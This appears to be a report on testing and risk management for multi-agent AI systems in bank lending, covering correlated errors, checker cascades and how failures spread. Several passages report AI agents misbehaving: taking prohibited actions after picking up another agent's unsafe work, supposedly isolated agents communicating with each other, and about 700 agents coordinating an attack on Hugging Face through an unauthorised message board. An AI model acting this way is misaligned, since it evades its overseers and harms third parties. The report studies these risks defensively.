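The researchers support the argument with a counterexample, given here in scorecard points. Two groups of firms are equally creditworthy, and each group's estimated scores are spread evenly from 560 to 660. One group has long credit histories. The other has "thin files", meaning little recorded credit, so its estimates are less certain. A cautious agent subtracts 10 points from firms with long histories and 30 from firms with thin files, then approves any firm that still has at least 600. It approves half of the first group but only 30% of the second. The local check tests whether two firms with the same reduced score receive the same decision. They always do, so the agent passes even though the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points.

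This example contains a single agent, and a validator could find the gap by comparing that agent's approval rates for the two groups. The counterexample proves that passing a consistency check does not guarantee similar approval rates, so the local check was the wrong one. It does not show that interaction between agents caused harm. The Santander researchers themselves write that the result is not a universal theorem.

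Their simulation has 200 credit components, which are simple decision rules rather than language models. Both groups of applicants are again equally creditworthy, but the estimates for the thin-file group have a standard error of 0.65 instead of 0.30. Over 400 steps, the components become more cautious about uncertain estimates. The gap in approval rates grows from 0.05, the chosen limit, to 0.41, but no component fails its local check. In a second version, software monitors the gap across the whole population. When the gap exceeds the limit, the software reduces the authority of a tenth of the components and applies a correction proportional to the excess. The gap then stays at 0.052.

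The simulation's settings guarantee the rise in caution. The caution parameter starts at about 0.3 and changes at each step by a random amount that averages 0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.004, so almost every change is an increase, even though the components are described as reacting to a shared signal about losses. One component on the same schedule should produce much the same average gap as 200, so the simulation is weak evidence about groups of agents.

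The population-level control also succeeds partly because of the simulation's design, in which the software has the exact gap and can correct it at once. A bank would face delays, unreliable data on group membership and loans it did not want to lose, all of which the researchers leave to field tests. The simulation still supports the narrower conclusion that a bank can miss a large approval gap if it never measures gaps across its whole lending operation, even when every local control appears to be working.

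### What would count as an interaction effect

To show that interaction caused a problem, a bank has to apply the same outcome test to the agents alone and together. It also has to test the agents' combined outputs when they do not communicate, so that it can separate the effect of their messages from the effect of mixing different models. The evidence that interaction caused the problem is strong if the problem disappears when the bank blocks a message and returns when the bank restores it, across enough applications to rule out chance.

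The closest evidence in credit comes from a research lab at the payments company Visa. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, assembled 20 teams of three different language models. Twelve teams predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and eight predicted whether customers of a German bank were high credit risks. The models gave their answers and reasons, read one another's, and revised their own until they agreed or reached five rounds. One measure of bias was the difference between the accuracy of predictions for men and for women.

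On the income task, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo had gaps of 0.109, 0.108 and 0.115 alone. Together they had larger gaps, of 0.133 and 0.136 in two discussion formats. Another team had gaps of 0.092 and 0.077, smaller than those of any of its members alone (0.095 to 0.109). Across all the teams, the median change in the gap was a reduction of 3% on the income task and 8% on the credit task. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% on the income task and 45% on the credit task.

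This is much closer to an interaction effect than the Santander counterexample, because the members and the team face the same outcome test. It still falls short, partly because the income test used only 488 people. If two-thirds were men, as in the full dataset, about seven changed decisions about men would raise the gap from 0.115 to 0.136. The long tail of bad results also depends on the comparison. Madigan and colleagues compared each team with each of its members, so a team can look worse simply because one member was unusually good. In one case the members had gaps of 0.080, 0.109 and 0.158, and the team had a gap of 0.099. That counts as a 24% increase over the best member, although the team did better than the members' average.

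A majority vote by the same three models, without discussion, would be a better baseline. If the vote had the same gap as the discussion, the mixture of models would be the cause. Either result would justify a bank testing the team as a whole, as Madigan and colleagues recommend. The fix would differ, though, because changing the messages will not help if the mixture is the cause.

### Experiments on teams of agents

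Other experiments cover office work, programming and planning. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. The paper sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. One type is failing to ask for clarification, the mistake the credit agent made when it received a revenue figure without dates. Two redesigns of the teams improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%.

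The failure rates come from older models such as GPT-4o, so they are a poor guide to current agents. They also do not measure how many failures interaction causes, because some of the listed failures, including disobeying instructions and stopping without checking the work, can occur in a single agent. The failure types are most useful as a source of test cases.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, directly compared teams of agents with single agents. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. In the four team designs, agents worked separately, reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or reported to a coordinator while also messaging one another directly.

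Teams did much better than a single agent on financial analysis. A single agent completed 34.9% of the tasks on average, and a team with a coordinator completed 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The work was easy to divide, because one agent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every team design did worse than a single agent. The success rate fell from 56.8% to 17.0% when the agents worked separately. The steps had to happen in order, and teams used their budget assigning agents to look up facts that were already visible. Across all tasks and team designs, the average change from using a team instead of a single agent was −0.3%.

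Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. A bank could easily misread these figures, which estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. The rate of failed tasks rose far less, from 53.4% for single agents to 63.0% for separate agents, or about 1.2 times as many. The amplification figure also did not predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

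Their most robust finding was that adding agents tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this pattern holds for today's stronger models, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks. A bank should therefore compare the team with a single agent that has the same tools, at least for the document and credit work. The bank has other reasons to keep the payment agent separate, since a single agent with every permission could do more damage if something went wrong.

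None of the four team designs is a chain of specialists like the lending workflow. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer, with case studies of agents making forecasts. In one case, a chain of agents produced a confident forecast because the later stages did not check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, the agents criticised one another's forecasts, and a correct minority view disappeared. Each case covers one forecasting question, so it shows how a failure can happen but not how common it is. The first failure would be easy to reproduce in lending by giving the credit agent a well-written summary of an almost empty bank statement.

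Lists of failures also depend on who controls the agents. Cemri and colleagues studied teams that shared a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that have private information and act for different parties, and it describes some failures with no counterpart on the earlier list. In one, an agent has a useful capability that the others never discover. The five lending agents all work for the bank, but if a vendor hides part of its agent's state, the bank may need test cases from both lists.

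### Requirements and pairs

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if each agent has been judged safe. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, recommends running the assembled system for many rounds in a sandbox, which is an isolated test environment. It notes that an organisation has the most control when it governs every agent itself. A bank can put all five lending agents in one sandbox if its contracts allow it.

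Before testing, the bank has to state what the workflow as a whole must do, since each agent's specification covers only its own step. For the lending workflow, the list could include these:

- The revenue figure behind every approved loan covers the latest 12 months.
- No payment goes to an account that changed after approval unless an employee has confirmed the change by phone.
- If one group's rate of completed loans falls below 80% of another's, the bank investigates.
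- After agents have sent an application back and forth ten times, a person takes over.

Software can check each of these against the records. The executive accountable for the loans should approve the list and its pass marks.

The bank can then test the agents in pairs. Five agents make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. In the inventory's graph of the lending workflow, five pairs hand work to each other directly, three affect each other only through the shared case file, and two exchange nothing directly. The five pairs with direct handovers deserve the most testing effort, followed by the three linked only through the case file.

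Validators test the document and credit agents together by giving the document agent real bank statements and passing its summaries to the credit agent unedited. They should include statements that cover 18 months, mix currencies or have missing pages. Software then compares the revenue figure sent to the scorecard with the correct one. The "revenue" error would appear the first time a long statement went through.

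Pair tests also find simple faults quickly. *MASLab* (2025) analyzed one agent framework running on a small open model and found that answers in the wrong format accounted for 22% to 57% of failures, depending on the set of questions. Stronger models probably make fewer such mistakes, but they are still quicker to find between two agents than in a run of five.

Next, validators run the whole workflow on past applications, as they did with the credit agent alone. If each agent has a 1% error rate, 3,000 applications should produce no more than about 150 flawed results. Assuming the separate error rates are accurate, 200 flawed results would be about four standard deviations above that, so the validators should look for errors caused by the agents' interaction.

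Validators can narrow down the cause of a flaw by replacing one agent's output with an expert's version and rerunning the rest several times. For example, the flaw might disappear when an underwriter rewrites the document agent's summary. If the underwriter corrected a fact, the document agent was wrong. If the underwriter changed only the wording or layout, the fault lies in the handover, and the bank should fix the format the two agents use.

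### Choosing which versions to test

Each agent will also change over time. If the bank considers the previous, current and next versions of each of the five, there are 3^5 = 243 configurations. Running 3,000 applications through each configuration would take 729,000 trials. Reviewing those trials at 15 minutes each would take one person nearly a century of full-time work.

Testing fewer configurations means deciding which combinations matter. The ten pairs of agents have nine combinations of versions each, or 90 in total. The ten groups of three agents have 27 each, or 270 in total.

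| Test plan | Configurations | Combinations of two covered | Combinations of three covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current versions only | 1 | 10 of 90 | 10 of 270 |
| Change one agent at a time | 11 | 50 of 90 | 70 of 270 |
| Cover every combination of two | 11 | 90 of 90 | At most 110 of 270 |
| Test everything | 243 | 90 of 90 | 270 of 270 |

Software engineers often use the third plan, called pairwise testing, because many faults depend on only one or two settings. It needs 11 configurations here, no more than changing one agent at a time would need, but it mixes old and new versions in combinations the bank may never use. Changing one agent at a time matches how most updates arrive, and a failure is easier to trace because only one agent has changed.

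A sensible plan for the lending workflow is to run the full 3,000 trials on the configuration that the bank intends to launch, then change one agent at a time and run 100 applications through each of the ten resulting configurations. This requires 4,000 trials, or 1,000 hours of review. A hundred trials have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 3% of applications, but will usually miss one that affects 0.1%. The bank should also test a configuration in which all four agents on foundation model X change together, because an update to X could change them all. It needs to test any other combination before launching it.

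Testing every pair of agents can still miss a fault that involves three. For example, the credit agent might correctly convert an 18-month total of $450,000 into yearly revenue of $300,000 for the scorecard, but pass the original total to the offer agent without its dates. If the offer agent can lend up to 25% of yearly revenue, it would treat the $450,000 as one year's revenue and offer $112,500 instead of $75,000. A test of the document and credit agents would show the right recommendation, and a test of the credit and offer agents on ordinary one-year summaries would show the right loan amount, so the error would appear only when a long statement passes through all three agents.

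The numbers in the table also count versions, not inputs. A configuration can pass its trials and still fail on a kind of application missing from the test set. If agents save notes that affect later cases, a fault may depend on cases handled days earlier, so some tests have to run for many simulated days without resetting the memory.

### Replay, inserted faults and a limited launch

The bank can get more realistic tests by replaying a past month of applications in their original order. This keeps the messy documents and busy days that invented cases leave out. But the records can't show how an applicant would have responded to something new, such as a question from the offer agent that no employee asked at the time. To test negotiations, the bank has to simulate the applicants, perhaps with another language model, and the results depend on how closely the simulated applicants resemble real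 ones.

Validators can insert faults to test whether later agents catch earlier errors. For example, they might change the revenue figure in 200 summaries and find that the workflow corrects 150 before the loans are paid out. The catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%. At that rate, if the document agent makes ten such errors a day, about two or three would remain uncorrected when the loans are paid out. Validators should also test faults in tools. For instance, they can make the payment system report a timeout after a payment has gone through, to check whether the agent tries again and pays out the loan twice.

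Validators also need to watch for contact between agents that are supposed to be separate. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another. If agents in a bank's sandbox can do the same, the results of a test of one agent may reflect the behavior of several.

After these tests, the bank can launch the whole workflow in the same limited way as the credit agent, on 100 randomly chosen applications a day, with an employee checking each approved loan before payment. Random selection lets the bank compare the agents with its existing process on similar applicants. The bank has to count errors that employees correct as failures, or the workflow will look safer than it is.

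The first 3,000 applications are enough to find common errors but not to settle every question about fairness. Suppose 600 applicants belong to a smaller group with a 40% approval rate, and the rest have a 50% rate. The ratio of the two rates is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 89%. The bank would need more data to know whether the workflow meets its threshold.

Some interactions appear only at full volume. With 100 applications a day, two agents may never edit the same record at once, and a daily lending budget may never run out. The bank should therefore increase the volume in stages and recheck the workflow requirements at each stage before it removes the human review.

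## Measuring risk from shared models and spreading failures

Validators can run the five lending agents together and count the flawed applications, but they cannot test a whole bank in a sandbox. Foundation model X may also run agents in the call centre and the treasury department. Those agents don't exchange messages with the lending agents, but one faulty update to X could disrupt all of them at once. Where agents do exchange messages, a failure in one department could also spread to others.

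### Aggregate model risk in practice

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC attribute aggregate model risk to dependencies, shared data or methods, and anything else that could harm several models at once. A shared foundation model fits this description well, but the agencies give no formula for the risk.

Banks have seldom quantified aggregate model risk. A 2020 paper from the consultancy Guidehouse, *Can Aggregated Model Risk Be Larger Than the Sum*, reported that few institutions looked at risk across their whole inventory. A journal article, *On aggregate model risk management*, notes that the industry has no standard practice for measuring model risk at all. Senior managers typically receive counts instead, such as the number of models with a high risk rating or an overdue validation. These counts would be the same whether the five lending agents ran on one foundation model or on five.

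### Common-cause failure

When several parts of a system fail together because they share a component, engineers call it a common-cause failure. It limits how much safety a bank can gain from numbers. Suppose *K* agents do similar work, each agent's loss has a variance of 1, and any two losses have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the total is the sum of *K* variances and *K*(*K* − 1) covariances, and dividing it by *K*² gives the variance of the average:

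variance of the average loss = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*

At *r* = 0.3, this is 0.44 for five agents and 0.307 for 100. It never falls below 0.3, however many agents the bank adds. If the agents were independent, it would fall from 0.2 for five agents to 0.01 for 100.

Variance describes ordinary fluctuations, but the event a bank fears from a shared model is rare and large. Nagaraj and Lee model that event directly. In their model, the loss of agent *k* is

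*L*ₖ = *a*ₖ*J* + ξₖ

Here *J* is a shock common to all the agents. It equals *M* with probability *p* and zero otherwise, and *a*ₖ is the agent's exposure to it. The last term is the agent's own random loss. Nagaraj and Lee assume that these random losses have the same distribution, with mean μ and finite variance, and are independent of one another and of the shock. They also assume an average exposure of 1. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average over the worst outcomes, here the worst 5%, and assume that the shock is no more common than that. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss approaches

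*Mp*/0.05 + μ

In their illustration, *M* is 1, *p* is 3% and μ is 0.15. Of 100 periods, the worst five would be three with a shock, each with an average loss of 1.15, and two without, each with an average loss of 0.15. The mean loss over those five periods is 0.75, more than four times the expected loss of 0.18. Without the shock, the agents' own losses would average out and the mean would be 0.15. Nobody has yet calibrated these parameters to bank data.

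The mathematics comes from the theory of loan portfolios and is hard to dispute, but a bank can question the assumption about exposure, since an update to X might stop agents from reading bank statements correctly without affecting payments. The bank can also reduce its exposure by moving only half of its agents to a new version of X while it checks the results. In the illustration, this lowers the expected shortfall from 0.75 to 0.45, but it only helps if the provider lets customers stay on the old version for a while.

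### Two checkers

Shared weaknesses do the most damage where a bank relies on one agent to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the lending workflow produces 50 flawed applications a day, and an agent that checks them before payment misses 10%, or five. The bank adds a second checker that also misses 10%. If the two checkers' errors are independent, 1% of the flawed applications get past both, or one every two days. If the second checker misses 60% of what the first one missed, 6% get past both, or three a day. Testing each checker alone would show a 10% miss rate in both cases.

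When both checkers have the same miss rate *m*, the joint miss rate depends on the correlation *r* between their misses:

joint miss rate = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and miss 6% together, the correlation between their misses is about 0.56. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that for three or more checkers, correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them miss the same error. If three checkers each miss 10% of errors and every pair misses 6% together, all three could miss anywhere from 2% to 6% together. A bank therefore has to give all the checkers the same flawed applications and count those that every checker passes.

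The choice of flawed applications matters too. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors yet miss the ones the system it checks tends to make. Errors that validators invent, such as a revenue figure with a digit changed, can therefore make a checker look better than it is. The bank should also save the real errors that employees find during the limited launch as test cases.

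### How often language models fail together

Researchers have measured shared errors in two ways. The joint miss rate is how often two models are both wrong on the same item. Agreement is how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Whether agreement matters depends on how the check works. If a second agent recalculates a firm's yearly revenue and software compares the two figures, an error gets through only when both figures are wrong and they match. With a joint miss rate of 6% and agreement of 60%, errors would get through on 3.6% of items, and the comparison would flag the other 2.4%. If the second agent only answers "correct" or "incorrect", errors would get through on all 6%.

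*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of agreement between models, compared answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, which had 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A bank that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get less variety than it expects.

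High agreement can coexist with a low joint miss rate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. On questions that several got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of questions. Although at least one model was nearly always right, a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

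Chen measured joint failure among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of the models that answered the full set was correct. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on the same ten. Bank agents mostly write their own answers, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often they fail together.

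*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the closest measurement to the two-checker example. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models were wrong about 32% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. These figures imply that a second model would be wrong on about 59% of the items that the first got wrong. If two checkers each had a miss rate of 10% and the same correlation, the second would miss about 45% of what the first missed, for a joint miss rate of 4.5%.

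By the variance formula above, nine votes with that correlation are worth about 2.2 independent ones. On 5.1% of items, all nine models were wrong, and the best model did about as well as the whole panel. People disagree on some of the items, so a few of the shared errors may be defensible readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss with ten other judges, whose votes were worth 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

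### How failures spread

A failure can also start in one agent and pass to others along the links in the inventory's graph. If each affected agent affects *b* further agents on average, the expected total, including the first, is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … = 1/(1 − *b*)

The total is 2 agents at *b* = 0.5 and 10 at *b* = 0.9. If *b* is 1 or more, the sum has no upper bound, and only the number of agents in the bank limits the damage. Even when *b* is below 1, a bank can underestimate the risk if it relies on past incidents. At *b* = 0.9, if the number of agents that each failing agent affects varies randomly around its average, about 41% of failures stop at the first agent, so a bank could see several harmless incidents before a large one.

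A chain of five agents without loops can never have more than five failures, so the threshold matters mainly for banks with hundreds or thousands of agents. Nagaraj and Lee study large groups whose agents have random links, each of which passes on a failure with the same probability. Below *b* = 1, an outbreak reaches a negligible share of the group. Above it, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share *S* that satisfies

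*S* = 1 − e^(−*bS*)

That share is 31% at *b* = 1.2 and 80% at *b* = 2. Dividing the agents into four isolated groups would cut the 80% to 20% for a failure that starts in one place, but an attacker who starts in all four groups would bring it back to 80%. Real links are not random, so the threshold in a bank's own network may not be exactly 1.

Shared channels make the threshold easy to reach. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculates *b* by multiplying the number of agents that read a message by the probability that each one follows it and passes it on. If 200 agents read the same case file, *b* reaches 1 when each has only a 0.5% chance of doing so. Reducing the number of readers may be easier than making every agent more resistant.

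Bad data is the most ordinary kind of failure that spreads between agents. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents that turned company filings into financial reports. A model acting as auditor, without access to the correct figures, detected 72% of them after the first agent but only 51% after the last. By then, the agents had used a wrong cost to calculate a growth rate and included that rate in a confident explanation. When the only check was at the end, 58% of the errors survived, compared with 16% when there were checks at every handover. Most of that improvement came from the first check.

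The design of the comparison partly favours the early checks, because no agent came after the final check to correct an error. Singh and Pawar also gave the checks the correct figures to compare against, which a bank will not always have. In the lending workflow, however, the bank statements are available, so the best place for a check is between the document agent and the credit agent.

Misplaced trust can lead an agent to accept an error even when it has the evidence to reject it. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, identified 2,667 questions that an agent could answer correctly from its own evidence. After seeing another agent's message, the agent switched to a wrong answer on 297 of them, or 11%. The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined, the agent copied the wrong answer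 exactly from the message.

Neither telling agents to prioritize their own evidence nor letting them answer before they saw the first agent's message reduced the problem. Blocking the message altogether lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points when the first agent was right. Gong and colleagues' results give a bank a reason to hide the first checker's verdict from the second and have software compare the two verdicts.

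Agents can also pass on harmful plans. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 20 scenarios. Agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases when they took over unsafe work that another agent appeared to have begun. The rate was also higher than when they received the same harmful request directly. The researchers produced the unsafe work with a deliberately modified model and state that they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining chain from agent to agent.

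The best-documented case in a real system is the attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to an investigation that Wu and colleagues summarise, roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Their use of the board is evidence that the plan spread by persuasion. But agents built on similar models and given similar tasks might also have reached the same idea separately, which would make the attack partly a common-cause failure.

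Nagaraj and Lee warn that a bank cannot tell from total losses whether agents failed together because they share a weakness or because failures spread between them. To find out, the bank has to change which agents can contact one another and see whether the failures still coincide. The remedy depends on the cause, since blocking messages does not fix a weakness that every agent already has.

### Estimating spread in a bank

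Validators can also estimate *b* from the errors they plant in workflow tests, by counting how many agents pick up each error directly from the agent where it started. If 100 planted errors are picked up 70 times in this way, the estimate of *b* is 0.7 and the expected total is 3.3 agents. Given random variation alone, *b* could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.86, which corresponds to totals of about two to seven agents. The estimated total is least precise when *b* is near the threshold, which is where the bank most needs precision.

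Testing every route through a large network would take too long. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes measuring how each agent responds to misleading input and combining those measurements along the workflow. If the credit agent accepts 80% of wrong revenue figures and the offer agent acts on 90% of those, 72% of the errors should reach the loan offer. A bank should still test some complete routes, because an agent may react differently to an error that another agent has already repeated.

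The estimate also has to include every way a failure can spread. Nagaraj and Lee separate technical routes, such as a shared login, from persuasion, in which one agent talks another into a harmful action. If each affected agent reaches an average of 0.8 others by technical routes and 0.4 by persuasion, a security team that looked only at the technical routes would conclude that outbreaks die out. But the combined figure is 1.2, and outbreaks can grow when it is above 1. Adding the two figures assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the failure by both routes. If a persuaded agent can only persuade others, the larger figure determines whether an outbreak can grow, and 0.8 is still below the threshold.

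### Failing together without a shared model

Another result in the same paper challenges the idea that different foundation models are enough to keep agents' failures separate. Suppose each agent's loss has an independent part, with mean μ, plus a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss. The fraction measures how much an agent defers to the others, as when the credit agent adopts the document agent's view instead of checking the statements. In a large group, the average loss settles at

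μ/(1 − λ)

If λ is constant, deference raises losses but does not create a tail of extreme losses, because the independent parts still average out. Now suppose deference rises under stress. With μ = 0.15, Nagaraj and Lee set λ at 0.1 in calm periods and 0.6 in stressed ones, which occur 3% of the time. The average loss is then 0.167 in calm periods and 0.375 in stressed ones. The average over the worst 5% of periods is 0.29, compared with an expected loss of 0.17. Adding agents does not lower the 0.29 figure, even though no two agents share a model, a tool or an instruction.

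The agents do share the same stress, such as a flood of applications at the end of a quarter. Dividing them into groups would help if the groups faced stress at different times. With 64 such groups, the gap between the 0.29 and the expected loss nearly disappears. But dividing them achieves little if the stress is market-wide, because it would reach every group at once.

Nagaraj and Lee call rising deference a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it. They suggest repeating existing experiments on copying between agents, but giving the agents less time or conflicting evidence. A bank could test its own workflow by sending the credit agent wrong summaries on simulated quiet and busy days and comparing how often it accepts them. Agents of different firms in a market could also copy each other in this way.

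### Mixing vendors

Buying from more vendors, the usual advice for avoiding dependence on one foundation model, can make a workflow less reliable when every agent is necessary. If foundation models X and Y each have an outage on 1% of days, independently, a workflow that runs entirely on X stops on 1% of days, while one that needs both stops on 1.99%. Using different foundation models helps when one agent can take over from another or check its work, or when the agents do separate jobs and the bank can tolerate losing some of them.

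The table below applies the common-shock model, with its illustrative figures, to a large group of agents doing separate jobs. In the last two columns, half the agents run on X and half on Y, and each foundation model has a 3% chance of a shock.

| | All on X | Half on Y, independent shocks | Half on Y, which fails in 60% of X's shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that some agents suffer a shock | 3% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
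| Chance that all agents suffer a shock | 3% | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| Expected average loss | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of periods | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of periods | 1.15 | 0.70 | 1.15 |

With independent shocks, diversity makes bad periods more frequent but much less severe. With a 60% overlap, diversity no longer improves either measure of bad periods, although it still reduces the chance of losing every agent at once from 3% to 1.8%. The case for a second vendor depends heavily on the kind of failure. An outage or a botched update at one provider won't necessarily affect another, but two models with similar training may misread the same unusual bank statement.

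The evidence on shared errors suggests that combining models has a moderate benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining models made their failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. The gain depended mostly on which models the researchers combined. According to the same paper, vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes start from the same base model, so the fact that two models come from different vendors is weak evidence that they fail independently.

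Banks may be able to choose better pairs by comparing the models' outputs. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed answers from 38 models in pairs. If two answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns. When the models were then tested on different questions, the pairs that shared the least had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that shared the most. The relationship was modest (rank correlation of −0.22 after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning). Tieman and Markou tested models rather than complete agents, so a bank could use the method to make a shortlist and then measure joint misses itself.

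Diversity also adds work. If the bank keeps a second version of each lending agent on Y, it has five more agents to validate. At 3,000 trials per agent and 15 minutes of review per trial, validation would take 3,750 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Each of the five direct handovers between agents would have four combinations of versions to test instead of one. The bank would also have more contracts and updates to manage. A bank that cannot handle this work might end up with two poorly tested versions instead of one good one.

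The second model may also be weaker, and how much this matters depends on how the bank combines the results. In Chen's tests on hard questions, a majority vote of three models was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted it. When the models were of similar quality, combining them was about 2.7 points more accurate than asking the best model repeatedly.

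A weaker model can still be useful as a second checker if either checker can stop an application. Suppose the first checker misses 10% of errors. A second copy of it misses 60% of those, leaving 6% of all errors undetected. A different model that is worse overall but misses only 40% of the errors the first checker missed leaves 4%. But if the weaker model also wrongly stops 5% of the 950 sound applications a day, employees have about 48 more cases to review, which takes 12 hours.

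For the lending workflow, a complete second set of agents is probably not worth the cost. A checker between the document agent and the credit agent makes more sense, running on Y or whichever model shares the fewest misses with X. For the "revenue" error, an ordinary program that adds up the deposits and counts the months they cover would be better still, since it does not depend on a foundation model.

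### Setting the numbers without a loss history

A bank has little data to estimate the chance of a shock to X. Suppose it has used X for 36 months without one. If the true chance were 3% a month, the probability of seeing no shocks in that time would be 33%. If it were 8% a month, the probability would still be about 5%. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend assuming values for a stress test and varying them.

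The bank can start with a specific failure and calculate its cost. Suppose the payment agent makes 400 payments a day of $100,000 each, and an update to X makes it send 2% of them to the wrong account. If staff take two days to notice, the agent misdirects 16 payments, worth $1.6 million in total. If the bank recovers 40% of the money, it loses $960,000. The risk team would then use the inventory to find every other agent that runs on X and add the losses the same update could cause there.

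The bank can estimate what a safeguard is worth by repeating the calculation with the safeguard in place. If the bank had sent only 10% of payments through the new version for those two days, the expected loss would have been $96,000. The bank can make this comparison without knowing how often such an update will occur, but it needs to estimate that frequency to decide how much to spend on the safeguard.

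## Dealing with agents that belong to customers and other firms

The bank's inventory lists all of its own agents that run on foundation model X, but not the agents that applicants use. A borrower can start using an agent, rewrite its instructions or move it to another foundation model without telling the bank. The bank cannot list, inspect, validate or retire that agent, although its loan terms depend partly on what the agent does. Such agents are harder to handle with model risk management than anything inside the bank, because the discipline covers models that a bank builds or buys and provides little guidance on models used by the other party to a transaction.

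### An applicant's agent that asks many times

Suppose the offer agent's interest rates for one application vary randomly around an average of 9%, which validators have checked is right, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. A person would ask for a rate once or twice, but an applicant's agent can send 20 slightly different versions of the application and accept the lowest rate. If the rates are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the lowest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, or 8.53%. On a $100,000 loan, the bank loses about $470 of interest in the first year, even though the average rate it offers is still 9%.

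The applicant's agent can also find the bank's limits. Suppose it knows that the bank rejects a firm with revenue of $300,000 and approves the same firm at $450,000. It can try the midpoint, discard half of the range, and repeat. Eight attempts locate the cut-off to within $600, so a dishonest applicant knows how much to exaggerate.

Many repeated questions are innocent, such as asking what rate a smaller loan would carry, but the bank cannot tell from a single message which ones are. Its validation trials are also a poor guide, because they used past applications that did not depend on the offer agent's earlier answers.

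### Where agents from different firms meet

Shopping and payments are furthest along. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with tokens, which are substitute numbers for a customer's chosen card.

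The number of partners does not show how many purchases agents complete alone. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still carried out the transactions (*Agents of change*, 2026). Mastercard itself expects that customers will not let agents buy without restrictions at first, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026).

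*Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the card networks are also setting rules for agents in payments between companies, so procurement and treasury departments come next. Trading is further behind. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she warned that this could change quickly. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026) reports that traders still saw rogue agents and the value of human relationships as obstacles. The business loan negotiation in the lending example is therefore ahead of most current practice.

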